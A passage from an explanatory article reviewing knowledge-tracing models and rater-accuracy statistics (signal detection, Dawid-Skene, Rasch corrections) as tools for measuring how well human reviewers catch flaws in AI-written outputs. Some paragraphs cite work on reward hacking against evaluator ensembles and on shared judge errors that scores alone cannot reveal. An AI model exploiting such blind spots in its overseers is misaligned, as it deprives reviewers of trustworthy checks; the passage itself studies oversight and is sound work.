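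*When Knowledge-Tracing Rankings Depend on Available History* (Saputra, 2026) indicates roughly how large the gains are. The table shows results for 623 students on ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutoring platform. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a right answer and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC | Brier score |
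|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers overall | 0.50 | 0.220 |
| Share of right answers on the skill | 0.62 | 0.210 |
| BKT, untuned parameters | 0.67 | 0.219 |
| BKT, tuned parameters | 0.67 | 0.202 |
| Performance Factors Analysis | 0.70 | 0.198 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.75 | 0.180 |

Compared with predictions based only on students' overall success rate, the neural network reduced error by about 18% and tuned BKT by about 8%. Untuned BKT ranked answers better than the skill averages did, but its probabilities were worse. A firm that borrowed guess and slip rates from another group of reviewers could have the same problem.

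The network in this table also had more information than the other models. It received all of a student's earlier answers in order, while Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) received only counts for the skill in question. Saputra therefore took a new sample of 4,000 students and gave three models the same 20 previous answers. A logistic regression on counts scored 0.1767 and a recurrent network 0.1751. Saputra then added some information about order to the regression: whether the last answer was right, whether the last answer on the same skill was right, and how long ago that was. This improved the regression's score to 0.1739, better than the network's.

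The margin is tiny (0.00125, with a 95% interval from 0.00008 to 0.00243) and comes from one split of the data and one training run of the network, so it doesn't show that regression is the better method. However, the result suggests that part of the network's usual lead comes from its input. The published rankings also deserve caution because copies of the data differ. When Saputra compared a public copy of the 2009 ASSISTments data with the corrected official release, the records of 817 out of 4,148 students differed.

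*Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared language models, which can read the questions, with specialised models at predicting the answers of 1,600 students. The students answered 66.5% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would be 66.5% accurate. Three specialised models reached between 71.8% and 72.8%. Among the language models given only a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the 66.5% baseline, while Qwen 2.5 7B (64.6%) and GPT-4o mini (58.6%) did worse. A small Llama model scored 33.5% from a prompt, partly because it often ignored the required answer format, and 71.0% after further training on students' answers. Training on this kind of data thus seems to matter more than the type of model.

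The specialised models were also at least 600 times cheaper to run. But the comparison included only small language models, none close to the best models of late 2026, so how well those would do is unknown. Three of the four authors work for Eedi, an education company, and the team built the model that came first.

Accuracy also depends on when the prediction is made. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) revisits an earlier finding that deep models owe part of their advantage to better predictions when a student starts on a new skill. In its newer data, performance varies with the stage of practice and the type of problem. Saputra's results fit the earlier finding. The first time a student encountered a skill, the network's AUC was 0.72 against 0.65 for PFA, and on later occasions the gap narrowed to 0.75 against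 0.71. The network can use answers on other skills, which PFA ignores. For overseers, the first encounter often matters most, because a serious error may be of a kind they have never seen. A network could help there only if its training data included other people who had encountered that kind of error.

Most of these studies fit the model on one random group of students and test it on another. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) points out that this measures how well a model transfers to new students from the same platform and period, not to a later cohort or term. Algebra changes little from year to year, but AI systems and their errors change with every release, so a firm would have to test its model on verdicts that reviewers gave after the fitting period.

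### Knowledge carried outside the tutor

A tutor can use predictions of a student's next answer, but a teacher wants to know what the student can do without the tutor. Corbett and colleagues tested how well the model predicted this unaided performance. In their study, 25 students worked through five sections of the programming tutor to its mastery criterion. Along the way they took three tests, with exercises just like the tutor's but without its help. The model predicted average scores of 94%, 89% and 86%, but the students scored 88%, 81% and 81%.

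The model's average predicted scores were fairly close to the actual averages, though too high on every test. It was less successful at predicting differences between students. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24 on the first test, 0.36 on the second and 0.66 on the third, and only the last was statistically reliable. The first test was easy, so students' scores varied little and there were few differences to predict.

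The group considered three explanations for the overestimates. Students might have tried less hard on the tests, but those who scored below their predictions spent longer on the tests than the others did. Students might have forgotten the material, but the size of the overestimate was unrelated to how long ago they had studied it. The remaining explanation was incomplete transfer from the tutor to the tests. Some students had learned rules that worked only in the tutor, such as using whichever operator the on-screen skill meter had not yet ticked off, and the tutor gave them the same credit for these rules as for correct ones.

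Students with weak factual knowledge of the programming language were the most likely to have learned such rules. Students' scores on a test of these facts correlated at −0.63 with the size of the overestimate. When the researchers added the factual score to the model in a study of 16 students, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.34 to 0.55 on the second test and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the third. The samples are small, but the improvement is large, and it came from measuring understanding separately rather than from adding more exercises of the same type.

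In a follow-up experiment, 18 students used the standard tutor and 21 used a version that gave extra feedback about data structures and what the operators do. Students in both groups worked until the tutor's learner model put them above the same mastery threshold, which took almost the same number of exercises on average (39.8 and 38.7). On the test, the standard group scored 86% and the other group 96%. Half of the standard group got at least 90% right, compared with 90% of the other group. The model's estimates therefore did not reflect the large difference in what the two groups had learned.

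The algebra tutor produced a related error. In a lesson on objects thrown into the air, students had to work out an object's height at a given time, twice per problem. Error rates fell on the second occasion and rose again at the start of the next problem, because the second time students could repeat what they had just done. Treating both occasions as practice of one skill gave an estimated learning probability of 0.44 per opportunity, while using only the first occasion in each problem gave an estimate of 0.22. A reviewer who finds one mismatched reference in a report and then a second may likewise be repeating a check that they would not think of in the next report. A firm can test whether the reviewer thinks of the check each time by spreading its planted errors across reports.

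Scruggs and colleagues ran a larger test with data from 598 sixth-grade students who had practised four skills with decimal numbers and then taken a 43-item posttest. They fitted several models to the practice data and correlated each student's estimated knowledge of a skill with the posttest score on it. For BKT and PFA, they calculated the estimate both as the model's final value and as the average of its predictions over all the problems the student had attempted. DKT produces no estimate for a whole skill, so they could use only the average.

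| Skill (posttest items) | BKT, final | BKT, average | PFA, final | PFA, average | DKT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering decimals (22) | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Placing on a number line (6) | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Completing a sequence (4) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Adding decimals (11) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

BKT's final estimate, which tutors use to decide when a student may move on, has a correlation of 0.28 to 0.49 with posttest scores, so it accounts for 8% to 24% of their variation. Averaging raised the correlation on all four skills for PFA and on two for BKT, though BKT's drop on adding decimals was not statistically significant. Every method did worst on completing a sequence, probably in part because a four-item test is a noisy measure.

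An average over the whole course of practice, including the early mistakes, predicts better than the most recent estimate. To explain this, Scruggs and colleagues point to earlier findings on mastery learning, in which students practise until their estimates are high. The final estimates then barely differ, although the students do, and the overestimates are largest for students who needed the most remedial practice. Unlike the final estimate, the average still reflects that a student struggled.

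This explains only part of the result. The decimals software had no mastery rule, but each student solved 9 to 12 problems per skill, and on three of the skills nearly all the final estimates had moved close to 0 or 1. On the skill of ordering decimals, no final estimate was above 0.95 or below 0.05, yet averaging still helped a great deal. Averaging may also have helped because an average over many answers is less noisy than a BKT estimate that depends heavily on the last few.

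*How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out*, by Baker, Scruggs and colleagues, later examined students who played a learning game. According to Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025), in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, a very simple baseline tended to predict the students' posttest scores better than most knowledge tracing models did, including recent ones. They also cite a 2018 study in which BKT predicted posttest scores better than DKT, although DKT usually predicts next answers better. A firm that builds a learner model of its reviewers should therefore compare it with a measure as simple as the percentage of planted errors each reviewer catches, which may well perform better.

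### Effects on achievement

Corbett and colleagues compared the 25 students who worked to mastery in the programming tutor with 21 who did only the 38 required exercises, without the remedial ones that the learner model assigned. On the tests, 56% of the mastery group reached 90% correct, against 24% of the comparison group. The mastery group also did 29 more exercises on average. The result shows that extra practice under the model's direction helps, but not that the model directed it better than a rule giving every student 29 more exercises would have.

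Studies of whole courses also leave the tutor's own effect unclear. In 1993–94, students in the group's algebra course scored twice as high as comparison students on tests of the problem solving that the course emphasised, and 10% higher on standardised tests. Because the course had its own textbook, teacher training and style of teaching, Corbett and colleagues say they can credit the gains only to the full package. The difference between the two results also suggests that a tutor can look much better on tests that match its content.

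Reviews of the wider literature are favourable but do not isolate the model's effect either. Gervet and colleagues cite a 2011 review by VanLehn for the finding that tutoring systems can teach some subjects nearly as well as human tutors. Corbett and colleagues cite a 1990 meta-analysis by Kulik, Kulik and Bangert-Drowns, among other reviews, for the finding that mastery learning raises average achievement. In the self-paced courses they refer to, students study a unit, take a test, and repeat the cycle until they reach a set score, so mastery learning can evidently work with ordinary tests and no knowledge tracing.

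The largest experiment on a cognitive tutor tested an algebra course in ordinary schools, with no more support than any customer would get. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran it with about 6 million dollars from the US Department of Education. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) reports that the experiment included 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, with about 25,500 students. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them either to adopt the course or to keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second.

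In the first year the course made no detectable difference. The estimated effects were −0.10 standard deviations in high schools and −0.03 in middle schools, each with a margin of error of about 0.2, as Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, report. In the second year the estimates were 0.22 in high schools, with a margin of 0.2, and 0.19 in middle schools, with a margin of 0.3. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, the funder's summary, translates an effect of 0.2 into a move from the 50th to the 58th percentile. (It also counts fewer schools, 54 and 68.)

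The funder's summary reports a statistically significant second-year result for high schools. However, a review by the department's own What Works Clearinghouse, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), gives the high-school trial its top rating for design quality but lists neither year's result as significant. The estimate is 0.22 with a margin of 0.2, so a modest change in the analysis could move it to either side of the threshold. At most, the trial is reasonable evidence of a small benefit once a school has had a year to get used to the course.

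The software's logs make it harder to credit the learner model with this benefit. Israni and colleagues examined the records of 4,460 students at 18 of the high schools that used the course. Between the first year and the second, the median time on the software fell from 33 hours to 24 and the median number of problems from 309 to 228. Many schools also switched to customised versions that changed the order of topics. Students mastered about 85% of the sections they worked on in the first year and 81% in the second. The benefit appeared in the second year, when students used the tutor less and followed its design less closely. Perhaps teachers had learned how to fit the software into their lessons, but the logs can't show whether they had.

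Sales and Pane tested whether students who master more of their sections benefit more from the tutor, as they should if mastery is what makes it work. Students in the control schools never used the software, so nobody knows how many sections they would have mastered. Sales and Pane used an item response model to give each tutor student a score for the tendency to master sections. They then used test scores and background to predict what each control student's mastery score would have been, and compared tutor and control students with similar mastery scores.

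The benefit was about 0.08 standard deviations smaller for students at the 75th percentile of the tendency to master sections than for students at the 25th. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so there may be no difference, but the large positive relationship expected under the mastery theory is unlikely. This evidence is indirect, because students who master more sections are stronger to begin with, and the tutor may do more for weak students for reasons unrelated to mastery.

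Teachers could override the software and move students out of a section before they had mastered it. In the log analysis, students whose teachers did this to them at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds, with a margin of error of 0.06. This gap is about three quarters the size of the tutor's whole effect in the second year. Teachers did not choose these students at random, and many had fallen behind the class. Israni and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured difference between the students as important as their earlier test scores would widen the margin to 0.14, and the range would only just exclude zero. The estimate also varied widely between classrooms and was positive in some.

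Both findings could be right, because they concern different events. In Sales and Pane's analysis, students who failed to master a section had worked the maximum number of problems before the software moved them on. In the other analysis, teachers moved students on early. The amount of practice may therefore matter more than whether the estimate reached 0.95. This reading also fits the laboratory result, but none of these studies varied the amount of practice and the use of the learner model separately. An experiment could do this by giving two groups the same number of extra exercises and using the model to choose them for only one group.

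### Teachers who see the estimates

In these studies, software mostly acted on the estimates by itself. A firm would more likely show them to a manager, who would decide whose approvals to recheck. The closest equivalent in education is a study by Khalid and colleagues, who asked whether teachers make better decisions with BKT and PFA, whose estimates they can interpret, than with DKT.

The first experiment was a simulation without teachers. Simulated students had two skills to learn from four possible tasks, and a program used one of the three models to choose each task and decide when to stop. With BKT or PFA, the students typically reached mastery after 6 tasks, the best achievable result. With DKT they needed 14. DKT also stopped too early in 24% of cases, and in most it never judged the student ready, so the session had to be ended after 30 tasks. BKT and DKT led to these very different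 decisions even though they predicted answers almost equally well, with accuracies of 70% and 72%. However, DKT was trained on only 500 simulated students, which is little data for a neural network, so a better-trained version might have done well.

Twelve university teachers then made the same decisions. The subject was made up (space travel for camels) so that no one could draw on real knowledge of it. With DKT, the teachers saw only the student's predicted chances of success, while with BKT and PFA they also saw a graph of the student's estimated ability. They rated the versions with graphs as more usable and more trustworthy. But the students reached mastery after a median of 8 tasks with BKT and 7 with either PFA or DKT. The advantage of the interpretable models had disappeared, largely because teachers without a graph picked the most useful task more often.

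The teachers also stopped before the student had reached mastery in 16% of the BKT sessions and 3% of the DKT sessions, or about six sessions and one session out of 36 for each model. The researchers suggest that teachers may have trusted BKT's graph too much, since it tended to overestimate the student's mastery. They also offer other explanations, including that teachers misread the graphs, and the study is small and artificial. It does show that people can trust a readable estimate without making better decisions. A manager who sees a reviewer's skill bar at 96% could likewise stop rechecking that reviewer's work too soon.

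### Expert adults and open-ended work

Some of this evidence comes from undergraduates rather than children. The programming tutor's students were at Carnegie Mellon and had strong mathematics scores, but they were beginners at programming and worked on short exercises. Someone who reviews AI-written reports may have decades of experience and take an hour over each one.

The findings on achievement matter least for expert overseers. A firm mainly wants to know which of their approvals it can trust, and it could use a learner model to find out without teaching them anything. Experts may also learn little from one report to the next, at least until the AI system changes, so the learning parameter may add little to the model.

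The findings on measurement seem more likely to carry over, because they don't depend on the learners' age or on algebra. Just as students learned to read the skill meter, a reviewer can learn what planted errors look like and still miss the errors that AI systems make on their own. The study of factual knowledge suggests testing separately whether reviewers understand how such errors arise. Even experts in a subject may know little about how language models fail.

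A shortage of data is a serious obstacle. In the decimals study, each student made about 118 scored attempts within six days. A reviewer who spends an hour on each report would need about three working weeks to produce as many verdicts, and few of those verdicts would concern an error the firm knew about. Asking for smaller judgements, such as one verdict per reference, would yield more data, but only for the parts of the work that can be divided this way.

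*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) comes closer to open-ended work than any of the tutoring studies. Its authors used records of students' web browsing to predict how well they had reasoned about material they found online, and tested the model on each of four tasks after fitting it to the other three. The authors could estimate how much the results would vary with different students, but not with different tasks, because four tasks were too few. They therefore limit their conclusions to those four. A firm that validated a model on four kinds of report would have equally little evidence about how well it would work on a fifth.

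The analysis also had to exclude responses from students who had opened fewer than two pages of content, because there was almost no activity to analyse. Yet the ratings of these responses did not differ systematically from the rest. If reviewers are similar, a manager can't conclude that a verdict is poor just because the reviewer opened few links.

*Beyond Agreement* (2025) is partly about working adults, in this case human tutors. It asks whether tutors' scores on training tasks and simulations reflect how they later teach, and reports finding no example in educational AI that demonstrated this kind of validity. It attributes the gap partly to cost. An equivalent study of overseers would estimate each reviewer's skills from training items, then compare those estimates with how many errors that reviewer catches in ordinary reports, where nothing marks an error as a test.

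## Rater accuracy and rater bias as measurable quantities

Managers who hire raters already have statistical models, drawn from work on perception experiments, medical records and exam marking, that estimate how often a rater is right and in which direction the rater tends to err. These models do not estimate what the rater knows, but for some purposes estimates of accuracy and bias are enough.

### Sensitivity and threshold

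If 95% of outputs are sound, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 95% of the time. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, avoids this problem by describing a reviewer with two numbers. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer tells flawed outputs from sound ones. The *threshold*, or criterion, is how much evidence of a flaw the reviewer needs before rejecting. Let H be the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests for people who work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

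d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer with a sensitivity d′ of 0 rejects flawed and sound outputs equally often. A reviewer with a higher threshold c needs more evidence before rejecting an output. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
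|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | – | – |
| Strict | 80% | 10% | 89.5% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Lenient | 50% | 1.7% | 95.9% | 2.12 | 1.06 |

The strict and lenient reviewers are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. The strict one has the lowest accuracy of the three because sound outputs are 19 times as common as flawed ones, so wrongly rejecting a tenth of the sound outputs adds more errors than catching extra flaws removes.

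Whether the strict reviewer is too strict depends on the stakes. The best policy is to reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

β = [P(sound) / P(flawed)] × [(value of passing a sound output + cost of rejecting it) / (value of catching a flaw + cost of missing it)]

With 95% of outputs sound and equal stakes, the right β is 19. The strict reviewer in effect uses a β of 1.6, which is right if catching a flaw matters about 12 times as much as passing a sound output. The lenient reviewer's β of 9.5 is right if it matters twice as much. A manager therefore has to decide how serious a missed flaw is before telling either reviewer to change. Of the four possible sources of an approval, missing knowledge and lapses of attention mostly lower d′, while a reviewer's values mostly affect c.

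In a 2026 paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested five language models as overseers and found a change in threshold alone. Each model had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models rejected at least 99% of the flawed recommendations, with or without an account of how the recommending AI had checked its work. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the strictest model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A test with only flawed recommendations would have missed this change. The two most advanced models barely changed, and people may react to such accounts differently.

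d′ is hard to estimate when a reviewer has seen few flaws, because their rejection rate for flawed items is then more likely to be exactly 0% or 100%, which makes Φ⁻¹ infinite. The usual correction, applied separately to flawed and sound items, adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items. This can mislead if the test has many more sound items than flawed ones. A reviewer who approves 5 flawed and 95 sound outputs without reading any of them gets corrected rejection rates of 8.3% and 0.5%, which give a d′ of about 1.2. With 50 of each, the same reviewer would get a d′ of 0, so a firm should test reviewers on roughly equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs.

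### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Calculating H and F requires knowing which outputs are flawed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates without that knowledge. It dealt with patient records, where doctors might report different answers for the same patient and nobody knew which was true.

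Their model gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each possible verdict. Each cell holds the probability that the rater gives that verdict to an item in that category. For approve-or-reject verdicts, the matrix contains the same information as H and F. The model also includes the prevalence of each category, such as the share of outputs that are flawed.

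If we knew which outputs were flawed, we could count each rater's errors, and if we knew the raters' error rates, we could work out which outputs were probably flawed. The estimation procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess for each output, such as taking the share of raters who rejected it as the probability that it is flawed.
2. Estimate the raters. To get a rater's H, add up the probabilities of being flawed over the outputs that the rater rejected, and divide by the same sum over all the outputs that the rater judged. Do the same with the probabilities of being sound to get F. The average probability of being flawed is the new prevalence.
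3. Estimate the outputs again. For each one, multiply the prevalence of flawed outputs by the probability that each rater would give their actual verdict on a flawed output. Do the same for sound outputs, then scale the two results so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through step 3 for an item with two possible categories, which we call flawed and sound. The prevalence of flawed outputs is 20%.

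| Rater | Rejects flawed outputs | Rejects sound outputs | Verdict on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Reject |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Reject |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Approve |

The two products are

flawed: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

sound: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

and the probability that the output is flawed is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. The model overrules the majority because the first two raters reject many sound outputs, while the third rarely approves a flawed one. In the next round of step 2, this output counts as 0.11 of a correct rejection by the first rater and 0.89 of a wrong one.

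The method handles some bad raters well. If a rater rejects 90% of outputs regardless of their quality, the verdicts have no effect. A rater who always gives the wrong verdict is as useful as one who is always right, because the model reverses the verdicts.

The same flexibility makes the categories ambiguous, because the model fits the data exactly as well if we swap the labels "flawed" and "sound" and reinterpret every rater's matrix accordingly. Software usually resolves this by assuming that raters do better than chance. With two categories, the starting assumptions recommended in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter of the manual for the statistics package Stan, imply that each rater is expected to be right 83% of the time. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies" if too many raters are consistently wrong.

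In *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023) checked the assumptions of Dawid and Skene's model on seven sets of verdicts from online workers, who did simple tasks such as spotting a kind of bird in a photograph. The typical worker's accuracy differed between the two categories by 7 to 41 percentage points, depending on the data set. This supports using a matrix instead of a single accuracy figure. But the model also assumes that all items in a category are equally hard, which the workers' answers contradicted in 10 of the 14 categories. Burrell and Schoenebeck also cite a 2019 finding that many elaborate methods do no better than a majority vote when each item has five or more verdicts.

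### What agreement between raters shows

Raters who agree with one another seem competent, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) observes that annotation projects usually try to maximise agreement. Suppose, though, that three raters judge a batch of outputs that all contain the same kind of flaw, and each rater independently recognises it 20% of the time. The chance that at least two of them reject a given output is

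3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The majority is right about 10% of the time, yet any two of the raters agree on 68% of the outputs (0.2² + 0.8²). The same pattern of verdicts would appear if every output were sound and each rater wrongly rejected 20% of them. Without gold items, a model that assumes raters beat chance will therefore estimate their accuracy at 80%.

A mixed batch doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 80% of outputs are sound, 10% have an obvious flaw that each rater catches 90% of the time, and 10% have a subtle flaw that each rater catches 20% of the time. Each rater also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs. Given unlimited data from three such raters, the Dawid-Skene model produces these estimates.

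| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are flawed | 20% | 10.8% |
| Flawed outputs that each rater rejects | 55% | 88% |
| Sound outputs that each rater rejects | 5% | 6.2% |

The model has in effect classed most of the outputs with the subtle flaw as sound. Its estimates reproduce the frequency of every combination of verdicts exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. With five raters, a model with a third category could identify a group of outputs that raters occasionally reject, but not whether these are flawed outputs that raters usually miss or sound outputs that look slightly odd. If the firm planted 50 outputs with the subtle flaw, each rater would reject only about 10 of them, which would make the problem obvious.

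The model goes wrong because it assumes that raters' errors are independent once we know the true category, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as its key assumption. In the example, the errors are independent for each kind of flaw but not for flawed outputs as a whole, since all three raters tend to miss the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, the rate is

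p₁p₂ + r √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Each of our raters misses 45% of flawed outputs. If their misses were uncorrelated, any two raters would both miss 20% of flawed outputs. The correlation is 0.49, and they both miss 32.5%.

Adding more raters helps little if they share a bias. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula by which k raters whose biases have a correlation of r remove as much bias as k / [1 + (k − 1)r] independent raters. Twelve raters whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 therefore remove only as much bias as 1.1 independent raters. Averaging their scores still reduces random error to 29% of one rater's, so the panel's score looks precise but is almost as biased as a single rater's.

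Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all judges share. If every judge gives confidently worded answers one point too many, the scores are the same as if those answers were one point better and the judges were unbiased. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a trusted answer, or a further assumption. The paper is about language models as judges, but the algebra applies equally to people.

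Pairs of contradictory statements can partly substitute for trusted answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked language models about pairs in which exactly one statement is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A judge who accepts both has made a mistake, even if nobody knows which statement is true. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were. The method cannot detect a judge who accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, as a person with a firm misconception would.

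Human experts can also agree closely on grades while making factual errors. In *Quality Action Assurance*, Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026) had four clinical examiners grade the same 30 medical students, who were treating a simulated child in virtual reality. The examiners explained their reasoning aloud, and the researchers compared what they said with a record of what each student had done. Agreement on grades was substantial to near-perfect (0.65 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect), yet 73 of the 120 assessments contained at least one false claim about what had happened. One examiner marked a student down for requesting a lumbar puncture when the student had not requested one. About half of the 104 errors affected no grade, which makes the high agreement less surprising, but correcting the others moved one student from a fail to a pass.

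Low agreement is equally weak evidence of incompetence. Many projects report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If 95% of outputs are sound and two raters are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of outputs. But two raters who approve that often would agree on 76% by luck, so their kappa is only 0.25. (Passonneau and Carpenter give a figure slightly below zero for this case, because they treat 90% as the rate at which the raters agree.)

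### Severity and centrality

Many raters give scores on a scale, for example from 1 to 7, instead of choosing between two verdicts. Two raters can then rank a set of outputs identically and still give different scores because one is harsher. This habit is called *severity*. *Centrality* is the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Exam boards have long corrected for both with the many-facet Rasch model, an extension of the Rasch model from item response theory. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

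log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an output receives score k rather than the score just below. The output takes the place of the exam candidate, and θ is its quality. The term δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion (coherence, for example), ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the rater's threshold for moving up to score k. If θ − δ − τₖ is 1, a rater of average severity (ρ = 0) chooses the higher of the two scores 73% of the time. This falls to 50% for a rater with a severity of 1 and rises to 88% for one with a severity of −1.

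A rater who favours middle scores gives the lowest scores only for very poor quality and the highest only for exceptional quality, so the rater's thresholds are far apart. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore measure this tendency, called centrality, by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds.

The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' work overlaps. If one group scores only one AI system's outputs and a second group scores only another's, lower scores for the second system could mean either that it is worse or that its raters are harsher.

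Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI collected for its research on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers, the first three sentences of the article, and differently trained models. Raters who scored the same summary agreed only modestly, with weighted kappa ranging from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Kappa was low partly because most raters gave so many 7s.

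Most raters were about average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also showed strong centrality. In the raw averages, the best model was T5, which had learned from human-written summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other source, including the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores misrepresented the models because some had harsher raters than others.

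The rater effects seem real, but the new ranking is less certain. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would lower all 19 scores and should have little effect on the ranking. A simpler model with no rater terms also produced part of the change, moving the human-feedback model from third place to second. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a joint version of the full model, so they fitted it to each source separately, and scores from separate fits are comparable only if their scales are linked. They also had no independent measure of quality to show which ranking was right, and they describe the results as a proof of concept.

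Better evidence that such corrections work comes from political science. In *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) simulated experts rating countries' freedom from political killings, using the pattern of assignments from a real survey. They set the true values themselves, so they could measure each method's error. Related item response models were more accurate than simple averages when the experts varied greatly in reliability and in their use of the scale, and about as accurate when the experts did not vary. The models cannot correct an error that most experts share, and Marquardt and Pemstein note that experts with similar errors "will reliably agree".

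Researchers now also apply the model to AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) found in *Rating the Raters* that nine language models differed systematically from people in their severity and use of the scale when rating hate speech.

### Competence and taste

All these models assume that each output has a true category or a true quality. That assumption may not hold when people choose between a brief answer and a detailed one. Suppose six of ten raters always prefer the brief answer and four always prefer the detailed one. The Dawid-Skene model would probably estimate that the brief answers are better and that the four raters are always wrong. It would then treat each of their votes for a detailed answer as more evidence for the brief one.

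Low agreement on such questions is therefore not a sign of error. But people also give answers when they have no genuine preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine the ratings. Their main test is consistency. A person with a genuine preference should give roughly the same answer when the question is repeated on another day or reworded.

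In PRISM, the public collection of ratings that supplied the earlier example about South Africa's president, the researchers found 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the ratings in 25 of these cases reflected no underlying preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, they thought people had formed a preference on the spot, depending on what they happened to notice. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These proportions apply only to ratings that were already inconsistent, and the researchers had to infer the reasons.

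A second data set, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 71% of the pairs of ratings differed by at most 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. One rater scored two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and 0, so at least one of those scores does not reflect the rater's values.

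Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. However, a rater who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores. The study leaves open whether removing these inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

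Consistency tests cannot detect raters who understand the question differently. One person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both will pass. More specific questions would help. In the example about the president, a developer could ask which answer names the right person and, separately, which answer the rater prefers. The developer could then check the first judgement against gold items and repeat the second question to see whether the preference is stable.

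### Separate skills and change over time

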